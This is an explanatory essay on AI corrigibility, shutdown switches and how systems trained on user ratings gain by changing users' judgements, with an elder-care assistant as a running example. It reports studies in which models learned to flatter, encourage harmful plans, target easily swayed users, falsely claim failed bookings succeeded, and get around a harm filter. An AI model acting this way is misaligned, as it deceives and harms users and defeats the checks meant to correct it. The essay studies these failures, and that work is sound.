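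But the dog's obedience is a preference, and a good enough smell might outweigh it. To rule that out, a designer can make the system compare plans first by whether they leave the person able to stop it, and consider other benefits only to break ties. A plan worth 1 to Joan that leaves the switch working then beats a plan worth 1,000 that disables it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a small set of objectives said to guarantee that a system accepts correction in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. It counts a switch as working only if the system ends up off when it waits and the person says "off". *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that this method doesn't need the system to be uncertain about what people want. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly calls for a system's preferences about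 shutdown to be independent of its preferences about everything else.

These proofs show what would follow if a system had such priorities, but engineers still have to give a trained system those priorities and check that it has them. A strict ranking is also awkward when outcomes are uncertain, because almost anything the assistant does will slightly change the chance that the switch works tomorrow, and even a tiny change would outweigh any benefit to Joan. Designers would have to decide which changes are small enough to ignore.

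Respecting Joan's right to correct the assistant can also make outcomes worse for her. If the assistant is right to be 95% confident and Joan errs one time in ten, acting is worth 9 points and deferring 8.5, so deferring loses half a point each time. But if the assistant is overconfident and acts of this kind are good only 60% of the time, acting is worth 2 points and deferring 5, so deferring gains 3. On these figures, deferring is better on average if there is more than a one-in-seven chance that the assistant is overconfident in this way. The assistant could do this calculation too, but an overconfident system would get it wrong. These points measure only how things turn out for Joan, and her right to decide doesn't rest on that.

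Some methods reduce a system's usefulness more than others. Thorstad describes agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to have no preference about how long they run, so that they would have no motive to avoid shutdown. In one small game, an agent can press a button that adds three steps to the usual two and brings more coins within reach. The trained agents choose between the two lengths at random, however many coins the longer game offers. An assistant trained this way might be as willing to end a useful service as to continue it. A rule against interfering with the shutdown switch reduces usefulness less, but a system may find a way around it, as Carey's example shows.

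Joan's right to stop the assistant doesn't oblige it to do whatever she says. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023), which concerns robots in care homes, discusses a resident with a mental condition who asks for a knife in the dining room. It recommends that a robot disobey requests likely to cause harm, and suggest another solution if it can. The assistant may likewise refuse to release a double dose of tablets, but if Joan tells it to stop managing her tablets, it should stop. For the toddler in the car, a parent should hold the switch instead. If Joan lost the capacity to decide, her right to stop the assistant should also pass to a person such as her daughter.

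Leaving the switch alone also burdens Joan much less than asking her about everything. At 95% confidence, consulting a perfect judge gains only half a point, which the nuisance of answering could easily cancel. Garber and colleagues assume that answering is no burden to her. If it is one, that is a further reason to let her give standing permission for small things, provided she can always stop them.

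### What correction takes in practice

*Corrigibility Transformation* lists three conditions that Carey and Tom Everitt proposed in 2023. A system should shut down when asked, keep the person informed enough to ask when shutting down would help, and make sure that shutting down does no harm. The second and third are easy to overlook, because a working off switch can still be useless if the person doesn't know when to use it or if using it does harm.

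Joan can correct only what she notices. She would notice a cancelled visit, but not that her daughter's calls had dwindled over six months. The assistant should give her a short, regular account of what it has started, stopped and changed. The account should include slow trends and compare how things are now with how they were before the assistant came. Her daughter should get a copy if Joan agrees, since a second reader may spot what Joan has got used to.

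She also needs time between when she hears about a plan and when it takes effect. A few seconds is enough before the assistant changes the radio, but she might need a week before it changes her Thursday routine. The harder an act is to undo, the longer the assistant should wait. If she doesn't respond, it should ask again.

Being able to stop an action helps little if the harm is already done. In the lunch example, suppose the assistant sends the invitation without asking and Joan calls the lunch off whenever it would be a bad one. If she can undo all the harm, the arrangement is worth 6, the same as asking a perfect judge. If half the harm is done before she calls it off, it is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. If she can't undo any of it, it is worth 2, the same as if she couldn't call the lunch off. The assistant should therefore proceed in stages where it can, for instance by skipping one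 card game before it gives up her seat. It has to ask first when an action can't be done in stages, such as giving a tablet or sending a harsh message to a friend.

Joan must also be able to manage without the assistant. If it alone can open the pill dispenser, switching it off could put her in hospital, and she will put up with a lot from it to avoid that. She needs a key to the dispenser, a telephone that works without the assistant, and the number of whoever drives her to cards. She should also be able to stop one function at a time, so that ending the evening chats doesn't end the reminders. Somebody ought to test these arrangements every few months, so that she doesn't first learn that a key is missing when she needs it.

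The switch should be as separate from the assistant as possible. If Joan can stop it only by speaking to it, the software she wants to stop has to recognise her words and act on them. A physical switch that cuts the power to the speakers and the screen comes closer to Carey's small module. If the switch breaks, the assistant should report it. Thorstad quotes a 2015 list by Nate Soares and colleagues, who ask that a correctable system tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons, and that it preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes. Software updates should therefore leave Joan's switch and the limits she has set unchanged.

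Finally, she must face no penalty or pressure for using the switch, just as when she refuses consent. The assistant shouldn't sulk, plead or make her explain herself. It may ask once why she stopped it, because the answer is useful, but she needn't reply. The manufacturer also has to be careful how it scores her decision. If every stop counts as a failure, training will favour versions of the assistant that she stops less often, including some that make stopping harder or less appealing.

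## Why a deferring system gains by changing its judges

A system that depends on someone's judgement may do better if that judgement changes, as when training discourages Joan from using the off switch. Whether the system does better depends on what its designers use the judgement for.

### Evidence or target

Designers can have the assistant treat Joan's judgement as evidence of what would be good for her, as the off-switch game treats people's answers. Or they can make her judgement the target, so that the assistant aims for the most favourable judgement it can get. A manufacturer does this when it adjusts the assistant according to Joan's satisfaction.

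If her judgement is evidence, tampering with it destroys information that the assistant needs. Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.5 that quiet evenings suit Joan. It expects her to say she is content 90% of the time if they do suit her, and 20% of the time if they don't. If it asks and she says she is content, its confidence rises to

0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.10) ≈ 0.82

If she says she isn't content, the assistant's confidence that she is content falls to about 0.11. But if it first flatters her until she would say she is content 90% of the time, whether or not she is, her answer carries no information and its confidence should stay at 0.5. An assistant that is trying to find out how she is therefore has no reason to flatter her. The drawback of such an assistant, as the off-switch calculation showed, is that it may overrule her when it is confident.

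This protection against tampering has two further limits. It works only if the assistant allows for its own influence. If it ignored the effect of the flattery, it would still raise its confidence to 0.82 after each "yes", but it would hear "yes" 90% of the time. Its average confidence would rise from 0.5 to about 0.75, although Joan's evenings would be no better. The protection also assumes that the assistant can't change what it is estimating. If the designers define welfare as getting what one wants, an assistant that teaches Joan to want only what it can easily supply has increased her welfare by their definition, and its evidence of the increase is accurate.

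If the assistant's target is her judgement, it has no independent estimate of her welfare with which to overrule her. A plan she rates badly has failed, whatever else it did for her. But the assistant can raise its score either by improving her evenings or by changing how she rates them.

### A model in which the judge can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this situation mathematically. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts step by step and collects points, called rewards. The standard model has one fixed rule for awarding points. Theirs, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, allows the rule to change. It has five elements:

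- the states that the outside world can be in, such as whether Joan has a visitor;
- the states that the person's mind can be in, each written θ (theta), which cover anything that affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions;
- the actions open to the system;
- the probabilities with which each action changes the world and the person's mind;
- a scoring rule for each state of mind, which gives the points that she would award to any action when in that state.

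The last element means that the same person can score the same event differently at different times. Joan might score an evening in January one way in autumn and another way in spring. The model doesn't specify which score counts, so the designers have to decide that when they choose an objective. One option, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, is to score each step by the person's judgement at that step and add up the scores. They argue that recommender systems that plan ahead in effect do this, because they count clicks as people make them.

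To say that a system changed someone, we need to know how she would have changed anyway. Carroll and colleagues use as their baseline the probability of each way her judgements might have developed if the system had always done nothing. A policy (a rule for what the system does in each situation) influences her if it changes those probabilities. An objective creates an influence incentive if and only if every policy that scores best on it influences her.

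This definition compares whole ranges of outcomes, so opposite changes can't cancel out as they can under Kanwal and Tran's limit on influence. But it needs a baseline in which the system does nothing, which Carroll and colleagues admit is hard to specify in practice. For Joan, doing nothing could mean that the assistant stays silent in her kitchen or that she never bought it, in which case her daughter might have rung more often. The baseline isn't an ideal either, because Joan might have become lonelier and more bitter if left to herself, so a departure from it could be good for her.

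### Bob and the conspiracy content

The main example is a man called Bob, whose system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his original state of mind, Bob gives +10 to being left alone and −100 to being shown the theories. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives +100 to seeing more and −100 to being left alone. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his original state of mind.

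The first exposure scores −100, because the original Bob judges it. The altered Bob judges every later one and gives +100.

| Steps so far | Total if the system leaves Bob alone | Total if it shows him conspiracy content every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

The system scores better over one or two steps by leaving Bob alone, but over three or more by converting him and keeping him converted. It acts against his judgement once to obtain the judgements he will give later, without ever concluding that it knows better than he does.

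Each version of Bob would apply his own scores to the whole period if he could. Over three steps, the original Bob would score the exposures at −300 and being left alone at 30, while the altered Bob would score them at +300 and −300. No policy is best by both standards. Under real-time reward, most of the scores come from the altered Bob, whom the system created, so his standard prevails.

Even if the later scores are right, concluding that Bob gains more than he loses requires assuming that 100 points mean the same to both versions of him, and philosophers and economists dispute whether one can make such comparisons. If the original Bob truly objected to becoming a conspiracy theorist, he might be expected to give it a much lower score. Carroll and colleagues reply that the altered Bob could then raise his scores to compensate, and the two could go on like this forever.

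A second example in the paper is harder to defend. One version of a person gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. The other gives 25 for being left alone and 20 for being influenced. Both prefer to be left alone, by the same margin. Yet over three steps, leaving the person alone scores 15, while influencing him twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system gains by changing him into someone who gives higher scores, against the wishes of both versions.

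### Long horizons and short ones

A system's horizon is the number of steps over which it adds up its score. Carroll and colleagues consider a simplified case in which a person has only two possible states of mind, nothing happens by chance, and a change from the original state to the other is permanent. They prove that real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough, provided that the system could, in the long run, average more points per step from the altered person than it ever could from the original one.

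A deferring system gains by changing a person because it loses points once and gains them at every later step. With Bob's numbers, the first exposure scores 110 points less than leaving him alone, and each later one scores 90 more. If he hated the material so much that he scored the first exposure −10,000, changing him would still produce a net gain from the 113th step, which is less than four months at one recommendation a day. Strong objections therefore delay the net gain but don't remove the incentive. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he recovers if the system stops, but the arithmetic is the same as long as it continues.

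Making the system look only one step ahead isn't enough to make it safe, as the clickbait example from Carroll and colleagues shows. A misleading headline gets more clicks than an honest one, but it leaves the reader disillusioned, so she values all later recommendations less. Suppose an honest headline scores 2 with a trusting reader, clickbait scores 3, and everything scores 1 once she is disillusioned. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait. Over three steps, starting with clickbait scores 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 and staying honest scores 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, so a system that looks further ahead would avoid starting with clickbait. But the best plan, which scores 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, is to be honest twice and then use clickbait on the last step, when there is no later trust to lose. In the model that Carroll and colleagues solve, the best policy also leaves clickbait until the end.

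YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon gives a system time for other kinds of influence, such as building a habit, which takes more than a single recommendation. Carroll and colleagues say it is still unknown whether recommender systems in use have discovered harmful strategies of this kind. They conclude that, in general, changing the horizon can't guarantee the removal of every influence incentive.

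A system may also, in effect, plan further ahead than its designers think. By 2016, YouTube was choosing each video partly by how long it expected the viewer to keep watching in that session. Such a system chooses only the next video, but its score for that video depends on what the viewer watches afterwards. If the company repeatedly retrains the system on the sessions its latest version produced, each round favours choices that led to long sessions. If its predictions are accurate enough and viewers' behaviour is stable, it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans the whole session. Real recommender systems meet these conditions only roughly, so nobody knows how far this effect goes in practice.

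### Four routes to a better verdict

The symbol θ combines several parts of a person's mind that a designer would want to treat separately. A system can change what someone wants, believes or says, and it can also affect who gets asked. A remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

Joan's evening chats are an example of the first route. Asking whether she really prefers the assistant's company would not reveal a problem, because by then she does prefer it.

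A system can gain by changing a person's beliefs even if her aims stay the same. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and it scores higher by soothing her worries about health than by constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied. She may care about her health as much as ever but no longer believe it is at risk. A designer could prevent this by scoring each action as Alice would judge it if her beliefs were correct, but someone would have to decide which beliefs are correct. The designer also couldn't stop the assistant from influencing beliefs altogether, because Joan can't judge a plan unless the assistant tells her about it.

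People can change what they say without changing what they want or what they believe about their own lives. Joan, for example, might give a dull evening a thumbs-up because she didn't want to seem ungrateful. Companies often train language models on the ratings of paid annotators, who compare answers and choose the better one. Carroll and colleagues point out that, unless the company takes precautions, this training may favour answers that win by flattering the annotator, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

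The fourth route falls outside the model, which follows one person. The annotators who help train language models are often not the people who will use them. Carroll and colleagues note that the direct incentive is then to influence the annotators, whatever happens to the users. An average rating can also rise because the group of raters changes. Suppose five users rate an assistant 8 and five rate it 4, for an average of 6. If three of the dissatisfied users cancel, the average rises to about 6.9, though nobody is any happier. A manufacturer that asks only current customers will count this as an improvement. In Joan's home, the assistant could benefit if her daughter became the judge and was easier to please, which is another reason to keep it from ruling on Joan's capacity.

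### Why nobody has to intend it

Suppose the manufacturer tests two versions of the assistant that differ only in when they start the evening chat. One starts at six and the other at seven, when many users' families tend to ring. Over the winter, some people with the later version lose touch with their families, grow fond of the chats and rate them highly. The manufacturer keeps the later version because its ratings are higher. This selection rewards the assistant's influence on its users, even though neither version contains any information about families and nobody at the company wanted to isolate anyone.

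Carroll and colleagues define influence incentives broadly enough to include side effects. In their extreme example, an objective rewards a system only for acting as randomly as possible. If random behaviour happens to change people, the objective creates an influence incentive because the best policy changes them, even though the system isn't rewarded for changing them. Other researchers use a narrower definition, under which a system has an incentive to control something only if doing so is a means to a higher score. The narrower definition helps an engineer find out why a system influences people, but the broader one is more useful to Joan because it covers changes to her whether or not they raise the system's score.

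*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) separates incentive from intent. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases the reward it gets during training. It has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect its objective. The paper stresses that intent in this sense implies nothing about whether the system has a mind or moral status, and that designers remain responsible for what it does. A system may never act on an incentive because it had too little data or training. It may also manipulate people when their ratings give it no incentive to, because it learned from human writing that contains manipulation.

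A nonconscious system therefore has the same influence incentive as a conscious one with the same objective, actions and users, because the incentive is defined by what the system can do, how people's judgements respond and how the designers calculate the score. A conscious assistant might enjoy Joan's praise or feel guilty about flattering her, and either feeling could affect what it did, but flattery would still raise its score by the same amount. Building the assistant without feelings would remove vanity as a motive for flattery, but also the guilt that might discourage it.

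### When changing someone's mind is legitimate

Teachers and therapists also change people's judgements. A good tutor may give a pupil a taste for mathematics that she would never have acquired alone, and Carroll and colleagues observe that such influence may be the main reason for building a tutoring system or a therapy chatbot. So designers need a way to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate influence.

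A system can't tell from the scores alone which changes to a judge are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is lying tired on the couch, scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While tired, Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. The nudge energises her, and she then scores another nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. These scores are identical to Bob's. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob, but a system that has only the scores must treat the two alike.

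In 2019, L. A. Paul and Sunstein proposed applying the "as judged by themselves" criterion after the nudge. Bob's conversion passes this test. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected that a nudge might manipulate a person into approving of it, and proposed that she should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after. Bob's conversion fails that test, but so does Diana's exercise, because she doesn't want the nudge while she is tired.

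A system could also pass Pettigrew's test one small step at a time. Suppose Joan chats with the assistant for half an hour each evening, and every month it suggests ten minutes more. Each time, she likes the idea beforehand and is glad afterwards. After a year she spends two and a half hours a night talking to it, which she would have refused at the start. To catch this, the test would have to cover the whole year, and someone would have to keep a record of what she thought at the start.

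Another approach is to look at how the influence works. Carroll, Chan and colleagues review definitions of manipulation and find that they draw on four features: whether the influencer has an incentive, whether it has intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. The philosophers they discuss disagree about which of these matter. Some require an intention to manipulate, while Marcia Baron requires only that the influencer intends to achieve some aim and is reckless about how. Her definition is a good fit for the manufacturer that kept the seven o'clock chats, if it never checked why the ratings had gone up.

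Harm is hard to use as a test here. Under one cited definition, an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. But the two versions of Bob disagree about whether he would have been better off, so we can't apply the definition without first deciding which one to believe.

Covertness is more promising. A person who doesn't know how a system is trying to change her can't consent to the change and may fail to resist it. When the assistant truthfully tells Joan that a tablet is making her dizzy, she can see what it is doing and check with her doctor, but she has no claim to dispute when its chats gradually displace her daughter's calls. But covertness is hard to measure. Users may be wrong about how a system works, its designers may not fully understand it, and people who are asked whether it changed them may say yes to be agreeable. Openness isn't sufficient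 either, since a system can openly pester someone until she gives in.

Nobody has settled what the philosopher Nora Ammann calls the problem of legitimate value change. But in ordinary life, we would want to know whether Diana asked for a trainer, which her scores leave out. If she signed up last week because she knows what she is like after work, the nudge carries out her own plan, and she can cancel it. Bob made no such request. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no direct way to express what a person wants done to her own preferences, so a designer has to find that out separately, before the system starts changing them.

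## What trained and deployed systems have done to users' judgements

A system with an influence incentive may never act on it, especially if real people are harder to change than Bob. Since 2024, researchers have looked for changes in users' judgements by training language models on users' ratings, analysing real conversations with chatbots, and giving volunteers chatbots that flatter them.

There is strong evidence that training on ratings can lead a system to exploit tastes people already have. There is reasonable evidence that one conversation with a chatbot can change someone's judgement straight afterwards, though it is less clear how much of this comes from flattery. The evidence that such changes last is thin, because it comes mostly from one three-week trial with small effects.

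### Learning what users reward

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, directly tested what training on ratings does. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. The model talked to simulated users, whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from other language models. The researchers trained it to give more replies like those the users had liked and fewer like those they had disliked, then collected new conversations and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

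Researchers trained models on user feedback in four settings. In one, users in therapy-style conversations described a temptation, such as drug use or violence, and rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage them to give in, and sometimes advised them how. In another, users asked political questions, and the model learned to agree strongly with whatever opinion the question revealed, however extreme.

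As a booking assistant, the model used a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say the booking had gone through. Sometimes it cast doubt on the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

In the remaining setting, users were considering doing something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The simulation gave those who went ahead a pleasant experience, which could raise their ratings of the chatbot's later replies. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead.

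Before this training, the model had behaved well except in some conversations about risky choices. Harmful replies became common within a few rounds.

These results support different conclusions about influence on the judge. In the therapy and political settings, the simulated users' standards never changed, so the model only had to learn what they already liked. In the booking setting, the model gave users a false belief about one fact. Only the setting with risky choices resembles Bob's case, because there the model steered simulated users into a condition in which they gave higher ratings. But the researchers had written that condition into the simulation, and they call the set-up unrealistic. The result shows that a model can learn in training to steer users into such a condition if one exists, but it doesn't show whether one exists in real people.

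### Singling out people who are easily swayed

Most people with a drug problem would not approve of a therapist who encouraged it, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated therapy users into two groups. One group had backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement. The other group made their own decisions and rewarded sound advice.

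Even when only 2% of users were easily swayed, a model trained to maximise user ratings learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while advising everyone else properly. Nobody had trained it to look for vulnerable people. It got the best ratings by giving each group what that group rewarded, a process companies call personalisation when the results are good. The model still targeted these users when the background information no longer described them as gullible, as long as something else set them apart.

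Behaviour this selective is easy to miss. Someone who read 50 of the model's conversations, chosen at random, would have more than a one in three chance of seeing none with an easily swayed user. Standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear, also failed to detect it. Even models trained entirely on easily swayed users often scored about the same as the original model, and the model trained with 2% of such users showed no difference.

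The researchers tried two remedies. One was to mix conventional safety examples into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they barely reduced harmful replies in the therapy setting. They did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the problem was shrinking.

The other remedy was to have a second AI model filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model discouraged users from booking instead. In the therapy and political settings, the filter could recognise plainly harmful replies and remove many of them, but the model still learned to produce such replies from the borderline examples that got through.

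Williams and colleagues also had a model trained in the therapy setting write out its reasoning where the user couldn't see it. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often added that it should manipulate or deceive her for her own benefit. This is poor evidence of intent, because written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal how a language model arrives at its answer. But it means that if Joan's assistant said an action was for her welfare, that alone would be no reason to trust it.

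Llama-3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, is small and old by 2026 standards. The researchers saw similar harm in Google's Gemma-2 models, which are also old but have up to 27 billion parameters. Training over as many as ten exchanges instead of one or two did not increase the harm further, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. The study therefore provides little evidence about slow influence, such as evening chats displacing Joan's daughter.

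It also had no real users. Williams and colleagues point to a 2024 study by Wen and others, which did involve people and found that training on human feedback can teach a language model to convince evaluators that wrong answers are right. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reports similar targeting in training meant to make chatbots empathetic, and contrasts it with the more usual case in which the system has no information about what kind of user it has. In theory, such a system learns to serve an average of its users. It would then not single anyone out, but people who never rewarded flattery might get some of it too.

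### What real users reward

In April 2025, OpenAI found a milder version of this problem in ChatGPT, a chatbot that people were already using. The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the chatbot's models, on Friday 25 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

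According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward in training. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The model did well on routine tests, but none of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial had liked it.

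That trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured success partly by thumbs-ups, the same kind of signal that had probably distorted the update. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people tire of, but it would help less if the system had made people easier to satisfy, as the theory of influence incentives predicts it might.

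OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that separated their effects, so nobody outside the company can say how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed. The episode is good evidence that real users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, but it provides no evidence that the update changed anyone's tastes in the few days it was available.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes another team that tried this kind of training, on a chatbot already in public use, and decided against it. The developers had built models to predict whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. They found that users often gave no thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, and tended to give one at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common. A system trained directly on those predictions could learn to ask less and flatter more, so the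 developers used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. Joan's assistant could similarly learn that playing her favourite song at the end of a dull evening earns a better rating.

Ratings of another chatbot, Claude, show a similar preference on a much larger scale. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They used an AI model to look for three kinds of "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if the AI might distort the user's picture of reality, makes moral judgements for the user, or takes over actions that depend on the user's values, such as writing a message that ends a relationship.

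Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of these kinds received a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. But people who rate conversations are not a random sample, and those seeking reassurance may rate more generously whatever they are told. The researchers also couldn't see how the same person would have rated a reply that left more of the thinking to them.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of a chatbot, one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming version, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk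 to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another version to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

In two experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people also preferred flattering replies. Those who received them gave quality ratings about 9% higher than people who received critical replies. They also trusted the AI more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

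Companies usually train a system on more than raw thumbs-ups, and often reward it according to a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited a disempowering answer, such as a request to be told what to do, and collected 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then had the preference model pick the best reply from larger and larger selections. As the selections grew, the share of disempowering replies among its picks would rise if the model favoured them and fall if it disfavoured them.

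The share barely changed, so on these prompts the preference model neither strongly rewarded nor strongly discouraged disempowering replies. This is better than one might expect from the users' ratings, but training on this preference model alone probably wouldn't remove such replies. The prompts weren't typical of real use, and the AI that classified the replies sometimes gave different labels to similar ones, so the test could have missed a modest preference.

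### Changing a verdict in one conversation

People who prefer flattery may still make up their own minds. Cheng and colleagues tested whether flattery changes how people judge their own conduct.

The researchers first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where readers had decided that the writer was. On average, eleven language models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. The researchers tested the models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, between March and August 2025, so the figure may not hold for newer ones. A later version by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), published in *Science* under the same title, reports that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did.

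In the main experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat some participants' actions as reasonable and justified, and the others' as unreasonable and unjustified. Afterwards, those who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point further towards "right" on a seven-point scale than the others did. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour.

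The differences were larger among 804 other people, who imagined themselves in a written dispute and read a single reply. People's minds are probably easier to change about a dispute they have only imagined. These participants' ratings of how right they were differed by about two points, and their willingness to repair the relationship differed by about one and a half.

The comparison has a serious weakness, because neither experiment included a neutral chatbot. The one-point gap could have appeared even if flattery had done nothing and criticism had persuaded people they were wrong. Cheng and colleagues also had no independent verdict on the real conflicts, so they couldn't tell which group judged itself more accurately. Straight after the conversation, they asked people what they intended to do, but they didn't check whether anyone later apologised.

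The *Science* version covers three experiments with 2,405 participants. The Decoder reports that neither a machine-like tone nor telling people a reply came from an AI removed the effect. In the earlier version, people described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Someone who believes she has received a neutral opinion has little reason to discount it, as she might discount a loyal friend's support.

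Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral comparison. Because language models tend to flatter even without instructions, they had a second AI process remove agreement and praise from the neutral chatbot's replies. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation didn't make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral one did. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, so the results don't contradict each other. But Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that part of the earlier gap came from the critical chatbot.

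In a further experiment, 592 people discussed a problem with either a flattering or a neutral chatbot, then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the flattering chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand, and felt less need to discuss the problem further.

Both effects were small. Psychologists usually call a Cohen's d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Cohen's d is the gap between two groups' averages divided by how widely individual answers vary. It was 0.18 for the expected effort and 0.26 for the feeling of having talked enough. Still, if Joan felt this way after an evening chat, she might not ring her daughter about the same worry.

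### Who regrets it

Researchers can't ethically try to give people delusions or talk them into ending relationships, so they have to study this kind of harm as it occurs in ordinary use.

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude's consumer service. A small AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and a larger one rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Severe potential to distort users' perception of reality was the most common of the three severe kinds and appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The other two each appeared in more than 0.01%.

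These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, the researchers' illustrative figure, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. The risk also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software, by far the most popular subject.

In most of the cases where the AI might have distorted reality, it agreed with what the user already suspected rather than inventing something new. In some severe cases, people described ordinary events such as technical glitches as proof that someone was spying on them, and the AI emphatically confirmed it. They often came back with a larger claim that built on the AI's answer, and the AI confirmed that too.

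The researchers looked for signs of actual harm as well as the potential for it. They found that users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations (about 720 in the sample) and had acted against their own values in 0.018% (about 270).

People who had adopted false beliefs, including elaborate conspiracy theories, mostly kept believing them, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes. Some had acted on the beliefs by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. By contrast, people who had sent messages Claude wrote for them, often to a partner or relative, frequently regretted it at once. Some said the message "wasn't me".

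The ratings followed the same pattern. In the separate set of rated conversations, the share of thumbs-ups was higher than average when users had adopted a false belief and much lower when they had acted against their own values.

The method explains part of this contrast. A conversation could count as a case of someone acting against her own values because she said she regretted it, whereas a false belief could count without any regret, so it is unsurprising that regret was common among the messages. The ratings from people with false beliefs matter more. A person can tell from her sister's reaction that a message doesn't sound like her, but someone convinced that her neighbours are spying on her has no such signal. As far as she can tell, the AI has helped her, so she won't correct it and her thumbs-up is sincere.

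The study can't show that Claude caused these beliefs. Many users arrived with suspicions and pressed for agreement, and there was no comparison group to show what they would have believed without Claude. The study examined each conversation in isolation, so it would have missed anyone who later regretted a decision and never told Claude. It therefore treats its figures for actual harm as probable underestimates.

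The grading is also open to some doubt. When the researchers compared the AI's grades with human ones, over 95% were within one level, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Two of the four researchers, including the lead author, worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. This gave them access to data that outsiders don't have, so outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis.

### Three weeks of flattery

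The longest of these experiments is a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, who randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. The chatbot users had 12 conversations about personal matters, choosing from topics the researchers had picked so that uncritical support could do some harm. Most topics involved something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. The researchers preregistered all five of their main experiments, which had 3,075 participants in total.

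At the start, most participants preferred to take personal problems to friends and family rather than to a chatbot. The flattering chatbot narrowed this preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the neutral one (d = 0.19). The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks, which suggests a quick shift more than a gradual one.

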